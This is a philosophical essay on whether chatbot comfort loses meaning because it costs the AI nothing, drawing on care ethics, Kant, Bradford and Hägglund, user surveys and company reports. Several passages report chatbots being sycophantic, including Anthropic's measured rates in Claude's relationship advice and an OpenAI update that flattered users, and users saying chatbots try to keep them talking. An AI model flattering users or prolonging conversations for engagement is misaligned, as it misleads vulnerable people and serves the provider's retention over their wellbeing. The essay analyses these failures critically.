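# Whether care from an AI keeps its meaning when it is neither scarce nor costly

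## The question and the ideas it needs

People turn to friends, relatives, nurses and counsellors for comfort, and many now also turn to chatbots. AI care is supportive or helping conduct by an AI system, whether or not the system feels or intends anything. Human carers have limited time, attention and strength, so their care has a cost, which includes the time, effort, money and opportunities they give up and any distress they suffer. Their care is also scarce, because attention given to one person cannot go to another at the same moment. A chatbot does not face these limits in the same way. The question is whether this makes its support worth less, or makes it convey less to the recipient.

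For example, a man whose father went into hospital in the evening is still awake at 2 a.m. He writes to someone about it and gets this answer: "That sounds frightening. You did what you could tonight. I'm here if you want to keep talking." If the answer comes from a friend who has to be at work at eight, the friend has given up sleep to write it, will be tired all day if the conversation goes on, and cannot sit up with anyone else in the meantime. The same words could also come from a chatbot. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that an AI will write back at length at 2 a.m. and stay for as long as the person needs, and "it's never tired, it's always patient."

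Since the words are the same, any difference lies outside them. Cost is one candidate, but the friend also knows the father, remembers last year's scare and will ask on Friday how the operation went. A third version of the case helps to separate cost from these other differences. Suppose the same friend is on a quiet night shift, bored and glad of the distraction. If the man values that reply just as much, lost sleep was never what mattered to him, and the chatbot's losing none hardly counts against it. If he values it less, cost makes some difference to him, and we still need to explain why.

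### Three senses of "meaningful"

A reply can be meaningful because it makes the recipient better off, as when the man calms down and sleeps. It can be meaningful because he learns something about the carer from it, for instance that this friend will put up with a bad day for his sake. Or it can be meaningful as part of a caring relationship, in which two people have a history and take turns needing help.

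Users' own reports suggest that people can feel better after talking to an AI without believing that it cares about them or that they have a real relationship with it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. About half (51%) agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, but only 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 31% considered their chatbot a friend. So at least 15% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better but did not agree that it cares about them. One respondent wrote that AI does not care, though it is "good at making me feel like it does", and added that "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships."

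### Two claims about cost

The evidential claim is that when a carer gives something up, this matters because it shows the recipient that the carer cares. The constitutive claim is that giving something up, taking risks or having limits is part of what makes care valuable, regardless of what it shows the recipient.

Two variations of the case show how the claims differ. Suppose the man already knows beyond doubt how much his friend cares. The lost sleep then gives him no new evidence, so it adds nothing on the evidential claim, but it still counts on the constitutive claim. Or suppose the friend pretends to have been up anyway, and the man believes it. On the evidential claim, the sacrifice then adds no meaning. A defender of the constitutive claim can still say that the man received something more valuable than he knew.

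Everyday explanations tend to mix the evidential and constitutive claims. The Association for Psychological Science article suggests that people value empathy partly because it demands something of the person giving it. When a friend sits through a difficult conversation, we recognise that the friend is choosing to invest something in us. This explanation involves both the evidential claim, which concerns what we recognise, and the constitutive claim, which concerns the investment itself.

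If cost matters only as evidence that the giver cares, other evidence could replace it, and someone who wants comfort rather than proof of regard loses nothing when the comfort is free. If cost is part of what makes care valuable, a chatbot can't make up for its absence by improving its words or its track record. The answer may also vary with the kind of help, since few people need their pharmacist to make a sacrifice when filling a prescription.

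### Care, and the parts of empathy

"Care" can name an attitude, a kind of work or a relationship. A nurse can do the work well for a patient she dislikes, and a cousin abroad can worry for weeks without doing anything to help. A chatbot that answers someone at 2 a.m. does the part of the work that consists of words. That leaves open whether there is any attitude behind the words, and whether a person and a program can have a relationship of care.

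In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) argues that true care accepts people as they are and also empowers them to care for each other and, where possible, to stop needing care. This requirement has little to do with sacrifice. He discusses E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small apartments while a Machine feeds them, gives them medicine and connects their calls. The Machine meets their immediate wants but leaves them unable to support one another. By Christian's standard, endless free support could fail even if every reply were good, because of what it did to people over the years.

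The word "empathy" also has several meanings. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Mark Davis, a psychologist at Eckerd College, and his colleagues distinguish between them. Perspective taking is building a model of what another person thinks or feels. Vicarious affect is having a feeling similar to one you see in another person. Sympathy, or compassion, is concern for another person's well-being and a wish to relieve their suffering. Davis and his colleagues warn against the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two phenomena are the same because they share a name.

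In the 2 a.m. case, the friend may work out that the man is tormented by not having called an ambulance sooner, may feel a knot in the stomach on reading his message, and may want his night to go better. Each of these burdens the friend differently. Working out what the man feels, called perspective taking, requires effort. Sharing the feeling is unpleasant, and years of it can contribute to compassion fatigue, the exhaustion and reduced capacity to care that come from repeated contact with others' suffering. Wanting to help leads the friend to give up sleep. A chatbot's reply can describe the man's guilt accurately, and so do for him what a friend's perspective taking does, but this doesn't show whether the chatbot shares his feeling or wants to help him. People who call AI empathic and people who call its empathy fake are often talking about different components of empathy.

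### How a language model produces a supportive reply

Most chatbots run on a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large amount of human writing. That writing includes many people consoling one another, so the model learns what usually follows when somebody describes a breakup or a frightening diagnosis.

A further stage steers the model toward answers that people like. Christian describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters see two answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores any answer by how well raters would probably like it. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, after a person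 had spent about an hour choosing between pairs of clips. The person only had to recognize a backflip, and a rater likewise need not be good at consoling people. Christian compares the result to the answer a focus group would most approve of, which is not the same as taking on the particular user's goals.

Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, thinks the quality of the comfort comes from something mundane, the averaging of many people's replies. In the Association for Psychological Science article, he compares it to the statistician Francis Galton's livestock fair of 1906, where hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow and the average was more accurate than most of the guesses. Averaging smooths out the extremes of individual replies, leaving "a synthesis of human empathy". If Thornton is right, the comforting phrases did once take somebody effort, but that effort wasn't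 made for the man who is reading them now.

Training for approval has a side effect, sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising people more than the facts warrant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what to do in their personal lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained Claude on artificial relationship scenarios, using another copy of Claude to grade two answers to each against the company's written principles. The next version, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, although Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from this training. The warmth of the 2 a.m. reply is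 therefore partly a design decision, which the company can change from one version to the next.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

Estimates of AI use for emotional support or companionship range from under 3% to a third, mostly because surveys ask different people different things. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five said they had used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Three months later, the Elon survey classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", a category that included anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves. The polling firm YouGov interviewed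 4,268 internet users to find the survey's 1,000 companion users (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). Of those 1,000, 38% had sought advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. These groups make up roughly 10% and 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figures for US adults.

Most people in Britain who use AI for emotional purposes do so only occasionally. In a survey of 2,028 people for *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, 33% had used AI this way in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Surveys limited to people who already use AI also give figures near a third. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), using data from December 2025, reports that 31% of regular users of language models talk through problems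 with them or ask for help with decisions. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, used it for such support.

The estimates for young people differ more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. But *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for that purpose, and nearly all of those who did were also getting help elsewhere. A teenager may well chat to an AI for company without thinking of it as mental health support, and the Gallup respondents were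 generally older and lived in many countries.

Counts of messages give smaller shares than counts of people. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. That is close to 50 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

### In what sense AI care is cheap

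One more reply costs the provider very little, and the provider can reply to millions of people in the same minute. The man at 2 a.m. doesn't keep anyone else from getting a reply. Some psychologists, including Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues, count AI's tirelessness in favour of empathic AI.

The service as a whole is not free. Providers pay for chips and electricity, and some users pay for subscriptions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) lists Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts for individuals, and cheaper plans generally have tighter limits on use. Services also go down. During outages of the companion app CharacterAI, the AI Security Institute saw spikes of negative posts in an online community for the app, where some users described symptoms of withdrawal. Providers also have an interest in keeping their customers. In the Elon survey, 27% said their chatbot at times wants to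 keep them talking, and 35% said it at times agrees with them too much.

The friend loses sleep for this man's sake, whereas the company pays for computing power to run a business and would pay for it whoever was typing. When capacity runs short, the company can ration by plan or by queue, without regard to how much any user matters to anyone. The company's spending therefore gives the man no evidence that someone cares about him, and it is also a poor substitute for sacrifice under the constitutive claim.

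Not everyone has a friend to compare with the chatbot. Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. They turned to AI because human care was scarce, and their realistic alternative at 2 a.m. may be no reply.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have experiences. The Association for Psychological Science article states flatly that language models have no emotions and do not care whether a user is suffering. Most of the argument about cost does not depend on settling this disagreement. If chatbots feel nothing, the 2 a.m. reply costs them nothing. If they do have experiences, answering may still not be a burden to them, and they may give nothing up by answering one person, since they can answer the others too. AI care would be costly in the way the friend's is only if the work itself were a hardship for them.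 A comforting message alone could not establish that, because a model trained on human writing could produce the same words either way.

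## Care ethics on attention, need and reciprocity

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that begins with people who need help and people who give it, instead of with rules or consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits its emergence in the 1980s mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who both accused older moral theories of male bias. Women did most of the caring that care ethicists had in mind, so these writers had practical reasons to ask how much a carer should give up. Most concluded that care usually requires some sacrifice from the carer and that the sacrifice can do harm, but few thought that sacrifice is what makes it care.

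### Attention and motive

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, calls the carer the "one-caring" and the recipient the "cared-for". The one-caring first becomes engrossed, taking in what the other person is going through before she treats it as a problem to solve. Her motives then shift toward his needs, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. Finally, the cared-for responds, which completes the relation. In Noddings's formal definition, W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X, in the sense just described, and X recognizes that W cares for him.

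Engrossment can be brief and unplanned. In a chapter included in Aiken's *Feminist Ethics*, Noddings imagines having lunch with a colleague she has never respected, who starts to talk about how the wartime navy treated him. For a moment she sees the scene with him. Her professional opinion of him stays the same, but she is now prepared to care for him. This demands little of her. She also writes that she feels no burden when her baby wriggles with delight at bath time, and says of caring, "I do not relinquish myself". Caring can still become a burden because a carer's energies are finite. People follow rules of politeness partly to save energy, and a caring person may dread the stray teenager at the front door, whose claim on her she cannot easily refuse.

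So for Noddings, caring usually takes something from the carer but doesn't have to. Her account does require a carer with concerns of her own. *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring* describes the carer as temporarily putting aside her own projects and needs. The bored friend on the quiet night shift can do that, even though answering takes almost nothing from the friend. A chatbot that has no projects has nothing to put aside. If chatbots are like that, the man at 2 a.m. may well feel that something is attending to him, but he can't recognize a shift of motive that never took place. The exchange then doesn't meet the carer's part of Noddings's definition.

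Human carers can fail to pay attention too. Noddings tells of parents who asked a school to move their gifted daughter up a grade. The staff smiled and said "We understand" and "Of course", but the parents grew increasingly frustrated because nobody was really listening. A current chatbot would probably do better, since its reply would address what the parents had said. But Noddings, in *Caring in education*, says that a carer's attention is more than diagnosis, because it leaves her open to being moved.

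Simone Weil, the French philosopher whom Noddings quotes on attention, asked for more. In an essay on school studies, Weil wrote that the attentive soul "empties itself of all its own contents" to receive the other person. Noddings replies that nobody can really do this, though a carer can quiet her own values until she has heard the other person out. In a 1942 letter to the poet Joë Bousquet, Weil called attention the rarest and purest form of generosity. By calling it rare, she seems to have meant that few people manage to attend to anyone, not that attention runs out. In the essay on school studies, she held that attention is a very great effort but doesn't in itself tire us, and that tired people can hardly attend at all. In her view, the friend at 2 a.m. gives a place at the centre of things, and losing sleep only makes that harder to give.

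Hershock (2026), in *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, writes from a Buddhist perspective that what we attend to demonstrates what matters to us. A friend could have attended to something else, so their attention is evidence that we matter to them. A chatbot's attention is poor evidence of this because it answers whoever writes to it.

Virginia Held, another care ethicist, treats care as both a practice and a value. The practice is the work of meeting needs, and the value is the standard for judging whether people do that work with sensitivity and concern. According to Noddings, Diemut Bubeck defines care by the practice alone, so that one person cares for another when she meets a need he can't meet himself, whatever her attitude. Held disagrees, because "an important aspect of care is how it expresses our attitudes and relationships". Neither definition mentions a loss to the carer. A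 chatbot that calms a man who can't calm himself comes close to meeting Bubeck's definition but falls well short of Held's.

### Self-sacrifice as a danger

Gilligan's objection to self-sacrifice came out of her interviews for *In a Different Voice* (1982) with women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy. She described a sequence in their thinking. A woman might begin by looking after herself to survive, then come to equate goodness with putting others first, and later reach a mature form of care in which she counts herself among the people who deserve it. A woman who leaves herself out altogether treats one person's needs as if they did not count, even though putting others first looks generous. Aiken summarizes Gilligan as saying that we are always in a relationship with someone, including ourselves, and adds that being moral does not always mean being selfless.

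Other feminists turned this criticism on care ethics itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that it is a "slave morality", Nietzsche's term for an outlook in which oppressed people praise the habits that keep them down. Noddings acknowledges the fear that women will end up doing all the caring. She answers that people in mature relationships regularly switch between giving and receiving care. This is little help to someone who nurses a parent with dementia for six years, because the parent can't take a turn as the carer.

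Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) is about people in that position. Kittay uses the term dependency work for looking after someone who can't manage alone. This work makes the carer dependent too, because she has less time to earn a living and has to put her own interests on hold. Kittay concludes that the rest of society owes the carer support, a principle she calls *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after the baby. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, draws on Kittay in listing what carers depend on: wages, social recognition and respite. Kittay assumes that dependency work nearly always requires sacrifice, but she sees the sacrifice as a reason why others owe the carer support, not as something that makes the care more precious.

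By these standards, a friend who answers every night until they fall ill is no better a carer than one who says at midnight, "I have to sleep now." Noddings writes that a carer whose caring has turned into "cares and burdens" may resolve to act as though she still cared. She calls this very dangerous, because the other person may see through it and the carer may feel only guilt and resistance. So a person who answers at 2 a.m. may also be only acting as though they care.

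Care ethicists give little support to the form of the constitutive claim that treats sacrifice as a source of value in its own right, although some philosophers do regard sacrifice that way. The work of care ethicists better fits a weaker version, in which care requires a carer who has needs of her own, whether or not she loses anything by caring.

Chatbots can relieve human carers of some work, which anyone who shares Kittay's concern should welcome. But they are also always available and never ask for anything, like the selfless carer that Gilligan thought women should stop trying to be. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who get used to such a partner may judge human carers more harshly or withdraw from them. The carers Kittay wanted to relieve would then be held to an impossible standard.

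### Tronto's elements applied to a chatbot

In *Moral Boundaries*, the political theorist Joan Tronto (1993) divides care into four parts that we can check separately: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in the work, and responsiveness to how the recipient takes it. She also ties care to action. If someone says he cares about world hunger but does nothing about it, Tronto writes, we would think he doesn't know what he is talking about. She also connects care with burden, because a carer accepts some kind of load, even if it is light.

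A chatbot is partly attentive. It picks up details in what the man writes, including a remark about the ambulance that a tired friend might miss. It won't notice that he has gone quiet, unless the company has programmed it to write first. Parks uses a fatal accident to show the difference between detecting something and noticing a person. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had registered an object six seconds before the impact, but nobody saw that a person was in danger. The software reclassified her several times, and the design left emergency braking to a safety driver who was not paying enough attention.

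Responsibility is the part of care that a chatbot most clearly lacks. If the friend promises to ring on Friday and forgets, the man can complain and the friend can make it up to him. A chatbot can make the same promise, and may even keep it, but there is no point in blaming it if it doesn't. Responsibility falls to the company, which decides what the chatbot should do when somebody mentions chest pains or suicide. The French philosopher Vanessa Nurock fears that companies will evade it. *A.I. doesn't care*, Richard Brons's review of her 2025 book for Ethics of Care, explains what she calls "deresponsibilization", in which people pass responsibility for a harm along to algorithms, corporations and collectives until it seems to vanish.

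Chatbots do best on competence, because work can be good without expressing any feeling. The man's chatbot can explain what the cardiologist meant and suggest what to ask in the morning, though it can't sit by his father's bed. Sycophancy, such as Anthropic found in Claude's advice on relationships, is a failure of competence. Only the company can test for it across thousands of conversations and retrain the model, so the company must supply part of the competence.

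Responsiveness depends on whether the recipient can show that the care has helped or hurt him, and on whether the carer adjusts. Within one conversation, a chatbot usually manages this. If a user writes that he doesn't want advice, the next reply will probably contain none. Slower harm is harder to report. Parks says companion robots often fail on responsiveness because users have no way to register their loneliness once the novelty fades. A company can see that a man talks to its app for three hours a night, but the usage figures would look the same whether he was recovering from a bad month or had stopped ringing his friends.

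Tronto added a fifth element, "caring with", in *Caring Democracy* (2013). It concerns whether a society distributes care and the work of caring in a way that is consistent with justice, equality and freedom. Parra Jounou and Tronto (2024) discuss her view that the shortage of care and the weakness of democracy are two aspects of the same problem. A chatbot can't meet or fail the standard of "caring with" by itself. A city that offers its lonely residents a free companion app may reach people who had nobody, but may also find it easier to close the day centre. On Tronto's view, the residents should have a say in the decision.

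None of Tronto's elements of care concerns what the carer loses. By her standards, the most serious shortcoming of AI care is that nobody in the conversation can be held responsible for it.

### Whether care must go both ways

Parents care for newborns who cannot care for them in return, so care can't depend on repayment. Earp and colleagues likewise define care as giving benefits in response to need without expecting direct compensation, and they distinguish it from three other functions of human relationships (transaction, hierarchy and mating). Proper behaviour depends on the role. If a lonely person confides in a chatbot, a reply that it can't discuss personal matters would be out of line from a wellness app but might be quite reasonable from a maths tutor.

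Noddings expects a little more of infants, who contribute by smiling, wriggling and reaching out. One mother in *Caring* admits that she enjoys the baby who looks back at her more than the one who gazes across the room. A chatbot user can easily give a similar response by writing that he feels calmer. The infant case can therefore justify accepting comfort without giving any back, but it can't show that the comforter cares. Parents usually care about their babies, and the dispute is over whether a chatbot cares about its user in any similar way.

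Earp and colleagues distinguish "caring about" someone, which is an attitude, from "caring behaviour", which is the work of care. Nurock makes almost the same distinction between "caring about" and "taking care of". Her example is Meyko, a robot that reminds children to take their medicine. A child who takes it "to please" Meyko benefits from the medicine but wrongly believes that Meyko cares about them. Adults who know what a chatbot is need not make this mistake, and may want only the caring behaviour, as patients often do from a nurse they will never see again.

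Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that you can't be friends with an AI, mainly because you can't sensibly care about it, rather than for the usual reason that it doesn't care about you. Friends want each other to do well for the other's own sake. This makes sense only if the other has a good of its own, with needs and interests that do not derive from someone else's purposes. A camel has such a good because its heart and legs serve its own life, whereas fresh oil is good for a car only because it helps the car do what people built it for. Lott and Hasselberger think that today's chatbots, like cars, have no good of their own.

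Lott and Hasselberger conclude that an AI character is a tool, like the software that runs it, because companies design both to serve users. This is their answer to users who may reply that they love the character and have no feelings about the software. They accept that what is good for the character differs from what is good for the program. In their example, an imaginary program called Lamentbot portrays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character happy, the character would be doing better, but the program would be broken.

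Nancy Jecker and Kate Darling both defend one-way attachments. Jecker, a bioethicist, proposes "e-friendship", in which a person feels affection for a robot and is committed to protecting it from harm. Darling, a roboticist, compares robots with pets and says that our ability to care for something need not depend on its ability to care back. Lott and Hasselberger accept that we can care about things that don't care about us, but they object that neither writer asks whether a robot has a good that anyone could care about for its own sake. Darling's comparison with pets even counts against her, because a dog can be hungry or content, which is why Lott and Hasselberger think people can be friends with animals. One-way care makes sense whenever the one who receives it can fare well or badly, as a baby can.

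The argument is weakest on whether chatbots can fare well or badly. Being made for a human purpose doesn't rule this out, since breeders produce guide dogs to serve people and the dogs still have good and bad lives. Lott and Hasselberger would answer that dogs are living beings and not mere tools. That answer rests mainly on dogs being alive, and it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that experiences or desires are enough to give something interests. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, reaches the same conclusion by assuming that language models have no consciousness, emotions or interests of their own. One reader asked in the comments why desires would not be enough for interests, and how Helton could be confident that the models have no desires. Another replied that the functions the models learn can probably explain their behaviour without desires, and Helton agreed. The case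 against friendship therefore depends more on the unsettled question of AI experience than the argument about cost does.

Lott and Hasselberger allow that some people benefit from AI companions. If they are right, the user can still get comfort, but he misses the pleasure of helping a friend do well and practice in the patience, forgiveness and generosity that friends demand of one another. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has also written about what caring does for the carer. Lott and Hasselberger observe that users praise AI companions for demanding no sacrifice from them. The user's lack of sacrifice may therefore matter more to friendship than the chatbot's.

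### The company's power to change a companion

In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from its companion app, Replika. Users returned to companions they had talked to for months or years and found them "cold", or "a different person". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, and withdrew it within days. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues from such cases that the moral problem is who controls the companion, and that better behaviour by the AI would not remove it.

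Lange holds that the norms of personal relationships presuppose three conditions. What each party contributes must come from that party, no outsider may decide at will how either of them behaves, and no outsider may replace one of them while the relationship officially continues. Two friends normally meet all three. So do a child and a nanny, because the parents can set the nanny's hours or dismiss her but can't change her temperament. A user and an AI companion don't, because the company can change the companion's temperament overnight.

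The user then has nobody to confront, because the companion he might reproach did not make the change. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Roxane falls in love with words that Cyrano supplies to Christian. Even if Roxane knew of the arrangement and reproached Christian, she would not be confronting the man who wrote the words.

According to Lange, this harms the relationship in several ways. A companion can express concern without anyone in the conversation taking on a commitment. A user can confide in it while a company outside the conversation decides how to treat what he says. After a hurtful change, no one in the conversation can apologize. Burdens matter here too, though they differ from the friend's lost sleep. People who change the terms of a friendship bear some of the consequences themselves, because it is their friendship as well. The company has no such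 stake in any one relationship, and it can revise millions of them with a single decision. Lange concludes that, unless weightier reasons justify it, it is wrong to design companions that invite the expectations of a personal relationship while the company keeps this power. That holds even if the company never misuses it.

Lange argues that a company can have special obligations to users even when they know they are dealing with a product. The argument compares the company to a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust. A line in the contract denying any special duty would not cancel the obligations created by the adviser's conduct. This is convincing for companions that people have lived with for a year. It is less convincing for someone who talks to a general chatbot on one bad night, and Lange grants that the argument is weaker where a company merely permits such use.

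Companies also need this power to repair bad care. OpenAI used it to withdraw the flattering update, and Anthropic used it to make Claude less sycophantic. Lange recommends independent review of updates, advance notice, and periods in which users can opt out of changes to a companion's personality. Review and notice are compatible with most repairs, but a right to opt out could leave the people who most enjoy the flattery with the version that flatters them. Lange exempts companions that run on the user's own computer and under the user's control, because no outsider can revise them. But the user can, and a man who dislikes what his companion says about his marriage could change its settings.

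## Philosophical arguments about sacrifice, finite lives and being chosen

Care ethicists give little support to the constitutive claim, but other philosophers offer reasons to believe it. They appeal to the difficulty of helping, the shortness of life, the choice of one person over another, and the willingness to keep helping if that came to require sacrifice.

### Whether difficulty adds worth

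The argument from difficulty is the simplest:

1. Help has more worth the harder it is for the helper to give.
2. Nothing is hard for a chatbot.
3. So a chatbot's help lacks some of the worth that a person's help can have.

The usual authority for the first premise is Immanuel Kant. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he imagines a philanthropist whose own sorrow has extinguished all his sympathy, though he can still help people in distress. If he "tears himself out of this dead insensibility" and helps them simply because it is his duty, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament but helps from duty, and rates his character very highly. According to Kant, someone who helps because he enjoys making others happy deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem.

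Kant cares here about the helper's motive rather than the helper's struggle. Long's *Temptation and Easy Virtue* points out that Kant never makes struggle a condition of moral worth. When duty and inclination conflict, we can more easily tell which of them moved the helper. Kant even thought we should learn to take pleasure in doing our duty. On this reading, the philanthropist's sorrow supports the evidential claim because it reveals a motive that sympathy might have hidden.

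The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the constitutive claim better support. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the summit by helicopter is not. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, but not for most other people. The product may be worthless, as standing on a mountaintop arguably is.

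Bradford explains why difficulty should be good by drawing on perfectionism, the theory that a person's good consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Reason is the traditional example, and Bradford adds the will, which we use most when something is hard. Bradford (2012) had already concluded in *The Value of Achievements* that difficulty is valuable in itself for this reason. Bradford counts raising a family and cultivating good relationships as achievements, so years spent looking after a sick father could be one too.

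But this account is about what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. If sitting up until four in the morning is an achievement, it improves the friend's life. The man who receives the messages shares in that value only if we also assume that the worth of an effort passes to the person who benefits from it. Some people feel this about a hand-knitted jumper, but it can't be true of all effort. A reply typed with the wrong hand would be harder to write but no more caring. Bradford also denies that we should always seek out difficulty. Washing clothes with a washboard would be an achievement, but most people have more valuable things to achieve.

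Bradford's 2015 book, *Achievement*, considers a violin virtuoso who plays a nearly impossible piece without effort. Bradford says the performance can still count as an achievement because the piece is difficult for most violinists. We could say the same of a chatbot that finds the right words for a frightened man, since many people would struggle to find them. But if the value comes from actually exercising the will, an effortless performance lacks that value, whether the performer is a person or a chatbot.

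Aristotle replies that a good person helps gladly. In *Book IV* of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Standard Ebooks), he says that a generous man gives with pleasure, or at least without pain. Someone who gives with pain shows that he would rather have kept the money. Similarly, most of us who write to a friend at 2 a.m. would rather the friend be glad we wrote than have to overcome a wish that we hadn't.

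Yet we do admire some people for helping when it is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* summarises the British philosopher Philippa Foot's explanation, which depends on the source of the difficulty. Helping is especially admirable if the difficulty comes from the helper's circumstances, as when someone comes to her for help while she is in deep grief, but not if it comes from a flaw in her character, such as callous indifference to suffering. By this distinction, Kant's grieving philanthropist deserves extra admiration, but his man who is cold by temperament does not. Long gives a more extreme example of a man who constantly wants to torture people in his basement and always resists. He struggles harder than almost anyone, but people who found out would be horrified.

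Long also explains why people should sometimes feel pain when they help others. Someone who runs into a burning building to save a stranger should be afraid, because she is risking her safety, which is a real good. An officer who has to tell families that a soldier has died should feel some reluctance. Similarly, a friend who left a feverish child alone to answer a message, and felt nothing, would be missing something important. The pain in these cases shows good judgment about what is at risk, but it isn't what makes the help good.

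So the first premise is false as it stands. This doesn't make a chatbot generous, because Aristotle also judges a gift against the giver's means. A poor man who gives a little may be more generous than a rich man who gives more, and Aristotle says people don't call princes prodigal because princes can hardly spend beyond their means. Similarly, a chatbot that can answer millions of people at once can hardly give beyond its means. Giving may also be easy for a chatbot because it has nothing to keep, whereas the generous man finds it easy because he would rather do the noble thing than keep his money.

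### Whether only mortals can care

Perhaps having something to lose is what matters, and the difficulty of helping is only a symptom of it. The argument then becomes:

1. Only a being that can lose something, or whose time is limited, can care about anything.
2. A chatbot can't lose anything, and its time is not limited in the relevant way.
3. So a chatbot can't care about anyone, however well it writes.

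Philosophical arguments about finite lives usually start from Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973). In the Karel Čapek play it discusses, an elixir has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everyone, and she refuses another dose. Williams argues that what he calls categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or to see a child grow up, give us reason to go on living. He thinks an endless life would eventually exhaust these desires, unless the person's character changed so much that the life no longer seemed to be hers.

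Williams's argument is about boredom, and it applies only to someone who has lived a long life and remembers it. A chatbot that starts each conversation with no memory of the last is not in Elina's position, so even if it had experiences, the argument would give us little reason to expect it to become indifferent.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) bears more directly on the scarcity of care. Scheffler argues that valuing things requires setting priorities among them, which we do because our time is limited. If we could do everything eventually, it would matter much less what we did first. He adds that we understand much of what we value, including health and safety, through the possibility of illness, injury and loss. The friend who answers the man at 2 a.m. gives up part of one of a limited number of nights, while a chatbot can answer him without leaving anything else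 undone.

The philosopher Martin Hägglund goes further in *This Life* (2019). He sets out the main argument in an essay published with responses by Neuhouser, Ypi and Suther in *Time and Timelessness* (2021). In 1975 the magazine *U.S. Catholic* asked whether heaven would be boring, and answered that souls there would be busy with "eternal social concern". Hägglund replies that they would have nothing to be concerned about, because "concern presupposes that something can go wrong or can be lost". He argues that an activity that could never stop would not need anyone to keep it going. He concludes that what we do and love can matter to us only if we understand ourselves as mortal.

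An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) argues that computers can't understand that all existence is finite, and that this makes even advanced models dangerously indifferent to our world. But it also suggests that people could make AI more responsible by strengthening its capacity to heed finitude. *Steward, but not care for, artificial intelligence* argues that AI has no moral claims on us because it lacks "stake-bearing vulnerability" (roughly, the capacity for things to go well or badly for it). Using this argument to show that AI can't care for us would require the further premise that only vulnerable beings can care.

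Hägglund's argument doesn't establish this premise. Love of All Wisdom's *Would eternal life be meaningless* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, calls it a surprisingly bad argument for rejecting eternal life, and prefers the Stoic reason that it is futile to want what we can never have. One problem is that Hägglund moves from the claim that something can be lost to the claim that the carer must be able to lose her own life. A nurse who could never die would still have plenty to be concerned about if her patients could. The man's father may not survive his operation, which gives anyone who cares about him a reason to worry, however long they expect to live.

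The immortal nurse can still suffer, because she can grieve for her patients. Could a being that had nothing to lose and never felt grief love anyone? Christian theologians have argued about this for centuries because of the doctrine of divine impassibility, which holds that nothing can cause God to suffer. Thomas Aquinas, its best-known medieval defender, held that to love someone is to will that person's good, and that God can do this without passion.

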